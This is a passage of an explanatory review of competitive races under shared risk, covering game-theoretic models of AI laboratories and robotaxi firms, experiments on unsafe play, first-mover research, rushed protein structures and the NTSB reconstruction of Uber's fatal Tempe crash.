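Suppose p is 0.3 and a firm faces a fast rival. With inheritance, the firm gets 0.53 if it is careful and 0.46 if it goes fast, so it does better to hold back and benefit if its rival has an accident. Without inheritance, it gets 0.33 if it is careful and 0.35 if it goes fast, because the rival's accident removes a prize that the firm might have won by racing. Each firm therefore races if it expects the other to, although each would get 0.50 if both were careful.

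If the rival inherits more than about 57 percent of the prize's value, two firms will not both race at any p above 0.25. For robotaxis, the share depends on how people react to a crash. Competitors inherit more if regulators suspend only one company's permit, because they can pick up its passengers, and less if the crash turns the public against every self-driving car.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a worse disaster would not make firms slow down. In its model, the catastrophe hits every player, so the loss appears in all of their payoffs and cancels out when each decides when to deploy. But the loss doesn't cancel if a firm can make the catastrophe less likely by holding back. In the two-firm example with p at 0.3, a firm that switches from fast to careful while its rival races lowers the chance of an accident from 30 percent to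 20 percent. If each firm also lost more than a sixth of the prize's value in an accident, being careful would become the better choice.

### When firms can see each other slow down

Unlike the two-firm example, in which each company chooses once, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

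A firm that races gains capability faster than one that keeps to the threshold, by 1 − g. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep to the threshold. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival carries on. Comparing the risk of disaster with these two amounts gives three cases:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a safe pace.
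- If it lies between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The middle case corresponds to p between 0.25 and 0.33 in the two-firm example when an accident destroys the prize. In one calculation, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and the risk of 0.9 falls between them. A firm slightly ahead of a racing rival gets 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it keeps racing, so it keeps racing even though the difference is less than 2 percent. It would do better to slow down if it could count on its rival to slow down once they were level.

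Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can develop in private before its rival notices can build a lasting lead. When the risk is moderate, pacing may survive a short delay before the rival notices, but not a long one. When the risk is low, the firms would race however short the delay.

Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information raises the risk, but teams in their model learn about each other's capability before making a single choice, which can give them a reason to gamble. Firms in the newer model see each other's conduct and can respond, so a firm that slows down can expect its rival to follow. For self-driving companies, disclosing how advanced their software was might therefore have had a different effect from disclosing what safety testing they had done.

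Firms that can see each other's conduct may still keep racing if they doubt that their rivals are rational. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modeled firms that can permanently stop development. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If they learn of a stop slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. When a firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, very low trust leads to a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, learning faster can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

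### More firms, and a prize not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed humans across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

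When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This result requires a shared hazard, because a firm could avoid the loss by leaving if only the winner suffered.

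Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI's arrival, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make a race between a few firms safer, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A firm that credibly commits to going slower can also lead its rivals to slow down.

### Gan's estimate for three AI laboratories

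*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three laboratories. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Faster research brings the prize sooner and improves the laboratory's odds of winning it, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake.

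In the model, racing laboratories use 50 percent of their computing power for this research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they use 0.06 percent and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. If the common rule could delay them by at most a year, the chance would be 47 percent.

A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much risk as the common rule would require, because the laboratory counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds and hopes to take the prize from the others. Neither incentive comes close to producing the race alone. If the prize didn't depend on speed, the laboratories would spend only 0.33 percent on research. If each had to count all the risk from its own research but still competed for the prize,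 they would spend 3.1 percent.

One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow only from 50 percent to 35 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57 percent, achieving 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude that rivals may slow down. In this model, though, rivals may speed up if the prize is smaller and the laboratory makes only a small cut.

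The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would spend 50 percent on research, and adjusted the reward for arriving early until the model produced that 50 percent. In the fitted model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The 69 months is an output of the model, but it depends on those inputs.

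Gan refits the model so that racing laboratories still spend 50 percent on research when the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25 percent. The common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 percent and allows the laboratories to spend 0.72 percent on research, which implies a takeoff of about 48 months by Gan's formula for arrival dates. The race for the prize now explains 44 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the incentives.

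The fit fails below about 12 percent, because the laboratories would then spend more than 50 percent even if speed did not affect who won the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. The surveys did not cover a takeoff at full speed, for which the risk should be higher, but they suggest that 75 percent is an extreme starting point.

The common rule is also not necessarily best for society. It maximizes the laboratories' own payoffs and leaves out what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

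### Why safety audits might not slow the race

Gan used the model to predict the effect of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and leaves the reward for arriving early unchanged.

Audits could still make the race less dangerous. If they led every laboratory to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 percent to 25, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 54. This would happen even though the laboratories would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50 percent to 75, which is all that would remain. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance would be 4 percent.

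If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the chance would fall to 63 percent at the original speed. But better safety makes speed less dangerous, so the laboratories would speed up and the chance would rise to 66 percent, undoing about a quarter of the improvement. These figures depend on the same assumptions as the rest of the model, and Gan does not estimate how well the audits would work.

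### How much time a shortcut saves

All of these models assume that less safety work means faster progress. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability, Han and colleagues treat unsafe work as faster, and the laboratories in Gan's model speed up when they accept more risk. The models can show which incentives are enough to start or stop a race, but they can't show that cutting safety work saves time in practice.

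In the two-firm example, whether going fast is worthwhile depends on how much speed a firm gains by skipping safety work. If skipping it raises the firm's rate from 1 to 1.5 instead of 2, going fast against a careful rival is worthwhile only when p is below 17 percent, not 25. Even a shortcut that guaranteed finishing first would not be worthwhile if p were above 50 percent, because a careful firm facing a careful rival already has an even chance of winning.

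The example also assumes that the accident happens after the race ends. A crash while a self-driving car is still being tested could make the firm that counts as fast in the model the slower one. Gan values a head start by multiplying a laboratory's odds by 2.5 for each year of lead. That would be enough to sustain the race, but Gan chose the number to fit an assumed speed, not from observations of how customers treat the firm that arrives first.

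## Experiments on how people behave in a race

The models in the previous section assume that firms choose the safety level that serves them best, or at least copy rivals that are doing well. Experimenters can test this assumption by putting people in a race and recording their choices. The results help explain why competitors cut safety, but they can't show whether doing so is profitable in a real market, because the experimenter decides how much faster an unsafe move is and what the winner receives.

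### A race with safe and unsafe moves

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned Han and colleagues' many-round model into a game that people played online in pairs. Each player represented a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so the average length was nine rounds.

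The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the safe player earned 0.6.

As in the original model, a setback wiped out everything a player had earned, and the risk of one rose in proportion to the share of unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. But only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

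These are the points that a player could expect from some simple strategies in a nine-round race:

| The player | The opponent | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, then safe | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
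| Safe once, then unsafe | Always unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

In the 60 and 90 percent groups, two players did far better if both stayed safe than if neither did. But a single unsafe move was enough to beat an opponent who was always safe, and it carried little risk even in the 90 percent group. In that group, a player whose opponent was always unsafe did best by falling half a step behind and letting the opponent win.

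### The predictions that failed

Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected players to choose unsafe less often in the 90 percent group than in the 60 percent group, and they expected a player's general willingness to take risks to affect how often that player chose unsafe. Neither prediction held up. In the main analysis, which covers 2,888 choices by 338 people from the second round onwards, players chose unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. Each player had also picked one of six coin-flip gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, and these picks did not predict how often they chose unsafe.

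In theory, players should respond much more sharply to the higher maximum. Suppose they can always play safe, always play unsafe, or start with either move and then copy the opponent's last one. If each player chooses the best reply to the other, both play unsafe throughout when the maximum is 60 percent and safe throughout when it is 90 percent. Real players did neither, and the version of the researchers' model that best fits the data includes a good deal of random behaviour. The higher maximum may also have made so little difference because edging ahead was valuable enough to make one or two unsafe moves worthwhile in either group.

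After the first results came in, Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group, whose players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time. In a direct comparison, that was significantly more than in the other two groups, although a caption in the paper reverses the direction. The difference was not significant in regressions that adjusted for players' age, sex, nationality and risk preference and allowed for the pairing. The groups also played at different times and had different mixes of players. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, against 23 percent of the 60 percent group. So it isn't clear that the lower risk caused the difference.

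### Copying the opponent and falling behind

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. These exploratory findings are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their opponents. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe, enough to raise a 45 percent chance to about 65 percent. The effect was smaller in the regression planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more prone to unsafe play than others. For a player who had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057). The computer matched players at random, so if both members of a pair tended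 to play unsafe, they had probably influenced each other at some point, though not necessarily from one round to the next.

The evidence that falling behind made people unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from two regressions that differ only in whether they control for a player's first move. In the regression with that control, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter after a round in which both players had been safe (p = 0.048). In the other, the effect was slightly smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). But after a player's own unsafe move, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

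These regressions may understate the effect of falling behind. A player could get ahead only by playing unsafe more often than the opponent, so the players in front tended to be those already inclined to play unsafe. For the same reason, the rules guaranteed that winners played unsafe more often than losers on average, so this difference is not evidence that recklessness is beneficial.

But trailing players also had a reason to play unsafe even if they couldn't catch up. An unsafe move always earned more in the round than a safe one, and losers could not suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of winning should have played unsafe every time. A self-driving company lacks this protection, because its cars can crash even when it is far behind its rivals.

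The stakes in the game were small. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and players received £2 for about 20 minutes of their time plus a bonus of at most £5. A setback cost the player some of that bonus and hurt nobody else. No regulator could stop a reckless player, and there were no customers to lose. Each player also decided alone, while in a company an engineer or a lawyer can object. In a real race, the prospect of injuring someone or losing a permit should make people more careful than the players were, but investors impatient for a launch could make them less careful.

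### How much people spend when they are ahead or behind

Earlier experiments on patent races left safety out and measured how much people invested in winning. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, which predicts that leaders put in more effort than followers and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Players who were level did invest more as they neared the end, but this may only have reflected a general tendency to invest more after making progress. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. The size of the gap mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicts, and the races did not tend towards monopoly as one player pulled away. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory "only limited support".

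Behaviour came closer to the theory in a more recent experiment, reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025). It used a step-by-step race like the one Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues described, in which a follower two or more steps behind should give up, but also let players benefit from a rival's research if they invested too. Players put in the most effort when they were level, less when ahead and the least when behind, and those who started ahead won more often. Their behaviour also moved closer to the predicted strategies in the second half of the sessions. But players wasted money even in races where one of them started ahead, for which the theory predicts no waste.

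Uncertainty about progress may explain the difference between the two experiments. In Kassab and Xie's races, effort always produced progress, so a follower could see that the race was lost. In Zizzo's, progress was uncertain, so a follower had more reason to keep trying. Self-driving research resembles Zizzo's races more closely because its timetable is uncertain.

In *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo had people compete for a series of prizes instead of one. In theory, small changes to the rules determine whether rivals keep competing or one of them becomes an entrenched leader. People's strategies varied far less between versions of the game than the theory predicts, and most versions tended towards an entrenched leader. This supports Ammann's expectation of a lasting lead more than Zizzo's first experiment did, although the game had no passengers or crashes.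 Investment was again highest when the rivals were close.

Tougher competition can discourage the player who is behind from investing. In the experiments in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014), a player who was a step ahead earned a monopoly profit and the other earned nothing. When the players were level, they split the whole monopoly profit, split half of it or earned nothing, depending on how competitive the market was. More competition made level players invest more, because they had more to gain from getting ahead. It made followers invest less, because drawing level was worth less to them. Competition reduced followers' investment more when the game had an 80 percent chance of ending after each round than when it had a 10 percent chance.

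### Who takes the biggest risks

None of these experiments found followers spending more than leaders, but followers may still take risks. A follower may never recover the money it spends, but it has much less to lose from a gamble because it was probably going to lose the race anyway. A company that is behind could therefore cut both its research budget and its safety testing.

Weightlifting gives unusually clear evidence of how rank affects risk-taking, because athletes must announce a weight before they try to lift it, which shows how much risk they meant to take whether or not they succeed. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at major championships. Athletes took more risk the further they were from first place, down to sixth. An athlete in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than the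 same athlete would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place, risk-taking declined, and below 17th it was no different from the leader's. Only the top three win medals, so an athlete in sixth can still hope to win one with a heavy lift, while one in 20th has little to gain from attempting it. If companies behave the same way, the biggest risks will come from those that are behind but still think they can catch up, as Uber did.

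Biathlon, which combines skiing and shooting, comes closer to a trade-off between speed and safety. Skiing hard just before a shooting round makes athletes miss more targets, and each miss carries a penalty. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) found that athletes skied faster before the final shooting round when more rivals were nearby or the nearest were closer, whether ahead or behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model likewise implies that teams cut safety more when they are close in capability. Unlike in the online race, participants who said they liked risk took more of it, but this did not explain the effect of close rivals.

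Other studies have found either that leaders took the risks or that there was no effect. In research on *Jeopardy!* tournaments reported by Huffington Post (2011), leaders with at least $9,300 were almost certain to advance. A bet could only reduce their chances, yet 43 percent of them made one. Boyle, one of the researchers, thought they cared too much about staying in the lead, and said such excessive risk-taking was much more common among leaders than followers. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examined professional teams and found no support for the prediction that those behind take more risk in the final stage.

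Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of gamble involved. *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, by Nieken and Sliwka, found that players in a two-person laboratory tournament mostly followed the theory, in which risk-taking depends on the size of the lead and on whether the rivals' gambles tend to succeed or fail together. If they do, the leader can protect its position by taking the same gamble as the follower. A leading robotaxi company might therefore copy a rival's early launch if the main uncertainty was whether the public would accept driverless cars. It would have less reason to copy a rival that skipped software tests, because a bug in the rival's software would not affect the leader's cars.

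The people who run companies may also react to rankings more strongly than the students and online volunteers in most experiments. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) tested 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they could see their rank, and also when the best performers earned more. Students did so only when money was at stake. A published league table of self-driving companies might therefore lead executives at the lowest-ranked companies to take more risk, even if it had no effect on sales.

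Competition can also lead people to take risks that are bad for them. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) ran laboratory tournaments in which taking no risk was the best strategy. Players took more risk when they had more opponents and when they heard about the winners' decisions. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of players chose the best strategy in the first rounds, and just over 30 percent did by the fifteenth. A company deciding when to take the driver out of its cars for the first time can't learn from repeated rounds as these players did.

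## How pioneers have fared in other industries

In the experiments, researchers decided in advance how much the winner would get, which nobody does in a real market. For about forty years, economists and marketing scholars have tried to measure how much of the reward in real markets goes to the pioneer, the first firm to sell a new kind of product.

### Why being first can help or hurt

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the early research and described three ways a pioneer might keep followers out. It can stay ahead technologically, by learning faster than its rivals or protecting what it knows with patents and secrecy. It can take scarce assets, such as the best sites. It can also make customers reluctant to leave, as airlines do with frequent flyer programmes. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) added network effects, which make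 a service more valuable as more people use it.

Ammann's learning curve is an example of the first mechanism, and a larger robotaxi fleet benefits from network effects. The other two mechanisms look weaker for robotaxis, because permits aren't scarce and a passenger can switch companies by opening another app.

Learning has protected pioneers less than Ammann's argument suggests. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites Lieberman's research on 39 chemical industries, where experience gave firms a strong advantage but followers still entered late because knowledge of the production process spread. It also cites Mansfield's finding that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65 percent of what it had cost the pioneer, and copied 60 percent of such innovations within four years. Know-how can leak through publications, customers or employees who change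 jobs, as Levandowski did.

Followers also have advantages. The pioneer pays to educate customers and find out which designs work, and a follower can use the results for free. Pioneers may also adapt slowly because they have money tied up in old equipment or don't want to undercut their existing products. Pioneers that guess wrong about the market can end up with resources that don't suit it, as a robotaxi company would if it had thousands of cars built around outdated sensors.

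### Two ways of counting pioneers

Business surveys made pioneers look very successful. In the most widely used database, Profit Impact of Market Strategy (PIMS), someone at each business said whether it was "one of the pioneers", an early follower or a late entrant. Robinson and Fornell (1985) used PIMS data to study 371 consumer-goods businesses. The pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, against 17 percent for early followers and 12 percent for late entrants.

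Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that the database contained only surviving businesses. Fifty-two percent of the firms in it called themselves pioneers, including some that competed in the same market.

Golder and Tellis instead studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories using what people had written when each market was new, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. Old sources are useful because people can later mistake a successful follower for the pioneer. In the 1960s, the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and marvelled at its success, but a reader today would probably guess that the description referred to McDonald's.

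Golder and Tellis's main results cover 36 product categories. They exclude 14 others, such as soap and tea, that were too old for anyone to identify the first seller. Golder and Tellis chose 19 of the 36 in ways that should have favoured pioneers. Twelve came from a list of brands that led their markets in 1923, most of which still led in 1983, and seven had well-known supposed pioneers, such as Xerox and Polaroid. Even so, 17 of the 36 pioneers had failed, meaning the product was no longer sold under the original brand.

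Golder and Tellis also looked at early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow:

| | Self-described pioneers in PIMS | First firms to sell | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Lead their market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. The early leaders' results are so similar to those of the self-described pioneers that Golder and Tellis suspect the surveys counted early leaders as pioneers. One earlier study, for example, treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years before it.

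### How missing failures inflate the average

Suppose ten firms each pioneer a different market. Five fail, and the others end up with 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent of their markets. The ten pioneers have an average share of 10 percent, but a researcher who sees only the survivors will find an average of 20 percent.

Now suppose that in two of the markets where the pioneer failed, the current leader has a 50 percent share and describes itself as a pioneer. A survey would then show seven pioneers with an average share of 29 percent, although the ten actual pioneers still average 10 percent.

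In Golder and Tellis's data, the 19 surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent. Including the 17 that failed lowers the average to 10 percent. Surveys had found roughly 30 percent, so leaving out failures explains about half of the gap. Golder and Tellis think the rest probably comes from how the surveys identified pioneers. Judging the self-driving race only by the companies still operating would overstate pioneers' success in the same way.

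### Whether waiting is better

Golder and Tellis's results don't show that a firm improves its chances by waiting. An early leader is by definition a firm that has already done well, so its low failure rate is weak evidence about the prospects of a firm that decides to enter late. The study did not measure how often ordinary followers failed. It covered about ten brands per category, so their average market share couldn't exceed about 10 percent. By this rough measure, pioneers did about as well as a typical competitor. Lieberman and Montgomery also cite a 1995 review in which Kalyanaram and colleagues concluded that the order in which firms enter a market is unrelated to their long-term survival.

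The results also depend on how researchers define each market. Golder and Tellis counted 3M, which launched its Thermofax machine in 1950, as the pioneer of copiers, and Xerox as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the proportion of pioneers that still led their market from 11 to 14 percent. But Golder and Tellis argue that defining markets too narrowly makes every leader a pioneer. Claims to have been first in self-driving also depend on definitions, as Uber's Pittsburgh service showed.

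A brand can also disappear without its owners having failed. Many start-ups hope to sell to a larger company, and Golder and Tellis would count a pioneer as a failure if its buyer dropped the name, even if the sale made the founders rich.

### Market share and profit

A large market share does not prove that a pioneer benefited from moving first. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) found that studies were far more likely to report an advantage for pioneers if they measured success by market share. When they excluded market share and several other design choices they considered doubtful, the advantage disappeared.

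Boulding and Christen (2003) found in the PIMS data that pioneers were, on average, more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Lieberman and Montgomery explain that the pioneers kept their larger market share but had higher costs in the long run. Because the database leaves out firms that failed, the early advantage may be smaller than it appears.

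Twelve years of higher profits could easily justify going first, since a firm values early profits more than later ones. But a robotaxi company may spend much of that time paying for research and vehicles, and its advantage over followers might then be only that it loses less money.

Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", but that being first is better in some circumstances. He told UCLA Anderson Review that researchers still haven't worked out how to account for pioneers that went out of business.

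### What this predicts for robotaxis

Suarez and Lanzolla (2005) argue that a pioneer's prospects depend on how quickly the technology and the market change. Lieberman and Montgomery summarize the four combinations:

| Technology | Market | Example | Pioneer's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Scotch tape | A lasting advantage is possible |
| Slow | Fast | Sewing machines | A lasting advantage is likely if the pioneer can serve the growing market |
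| Fast | Slow | Digital cameras | An advantage is unlikely, even briefly |
| Fast | Fast | Personal computers | A brief gain is possible, but a lasting one is unlikely |

Singer became the leader in sewing machines, but Golder and Tellis found that four firms were selling them in 1849, two years before Singer did.

So far, robotaxis fit the digital camera row best, because the technology has changed quickly while the market has grown slowly and is still tiny. Under the framework, launching first in these conditions should bring little benefit, and a firm needs strong research and a great deal of money. If Evans is right that the cars will eventually have little left to improve, the technology will change more slowly, perhaps just as the market takes off. A lead would then be easier to keep, but the company leading at that point may not be the one that launched first.

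Mobile phone networks are more comparable to robotaxi services than sewing machines are, because they are also regulated and expensive to build. Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016) found that the European pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. An early robotaxi leader could lose its advantages in the same way if self-driving technology changes substantially.

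Regulation can help a pioneer by delaying its rivals, since pioneers tend to gain more market share when followers take longer to enter. But the pioneer has to persuade regulators and the public that the technology is safe, and followers can benefit from that work without doing it themselves.

High capital costs may leave a pioneer with an ageing fleet, but they also keep out rivals that can't raise enough money. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study of 4,480 firms in China in which pioneers that committed large resources had higher market shares and profits. Golder and Tellis also thought early leaders succeeded largely because they were willing to spend heavily on developing the market.

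Hamel (2001) compared spending heavily too soon to sprinting at the start of a marathon, and advised caution when a product faces difficult technical problems, needs new infrastructure or requires customers to change their habits. Robotaxi companies faced at least the technical problems and the need for customers to change their habits.

### Whether racing lowers quality

These studies compare firms by when they entered a market, but don't measure whether the early ones cut corners. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested more directly how racing affects quality, using structural biology. Researchers there compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures, such as how much detail the data captured.

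Hill and Stein studied 20,434 protein structures. They used facts available before work on each structure began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

The more promising proteins were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Researchers finished work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

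Promising proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for protein size reduced the difference in quality by only about 10 percent, but proteins can be difficult for other reasons. Hill and Stein therefore used publicly funded structural-genomics groups as a comparison. These groups aimed to cover a wide range of proteins and published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had less reason to race. They deposited 4,219 of the structures, and other laboratories deposited the remaining 16,215.

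The genomics groups took slightly longer over promising proteins, and the quality of their structures fell less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of laboratory to competition, which they estimate led researchers to finish promising proteins more than four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that drop would move a structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. The estimate assumes that promising proteins were no harder for one kind of laboratory than for the other. If the genomics groups also raced a little, the true effect is larger.

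Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having early results for a project. Those who read that another team was almost certainly working on something similar said they would finish in 11 months on average, while those who read that they probably had no rival said 17. The first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 percent lower. The project was imaginary, and only about a tenth of the biologists who received the survey completed it, but the results are consistent with the data on real proteins.

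Scientists rushed even though finishing second still brought some reward. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although the winners got more attention. A race can therefore reduce quality even if it isn't winner-take-all.

Later work recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but the first improvement usually required a new experiment and took an average of 3.1 years to appear, far longer than the few months saved by rushing. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The top figure is probably too high, because it counts every repeated structure, whether or not rushing made the repeat necessary.

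Scientists racing for credit are rewarded when they publish, while other people bear much of the burden of fixing poor work. A self-driving company has a similar incentive if it wants to announce the first driverless ride to impress investors or a buyer. A company that expects to run the service for years has more reason to be careful, because it will have to deal with its own crashes and recalls. A fatal crash is also irreversible, unlike a poor protein structure, which another laboratory can replace.

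Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced the pressure to rush. When a laboratory announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, the most uncertain part of the work, other laboratories usually let it finish the work. It could then take its time over the later steps, where extra care improves the result. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and researchers now tend to keep their projects secret.

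## What investigators found at Uber and Cruise

Investigators have reconstructed two serious crashes involving self-driving cars almost moment by moment. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and then dragged her about 20 feet. Both programmes have since ended. The evidence on whether haste helped cause the crashes is different from the evidence on whether the crashes ended the programmes.

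### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame, published its findings on Herzberg's death in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 44 mph at night, with a safety driver behind the wheel, when Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk.

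| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Will stay still, or continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Will stay still, then will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
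| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path, so a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software predicted an object's path partly from its past positions and discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, each time treating her as a new object. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers for this and they told investigators that they routinely encountered it.

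At 1.2 seconds before impact (1.3 in the NTSB's preliminary report), the car could no longer steer around her. The software then held off braking for a second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The pause also gave the safety driver time to take over, but the car gave no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would slow the car gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

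Without the pause, the car could have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, that would have cut the speed at impact only from 39 mph to about 35, because Uber's software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. After the crash, Uber let it build up four times as fast. With both changes, the speed at impact would have been about 23 mph by the same calculation.

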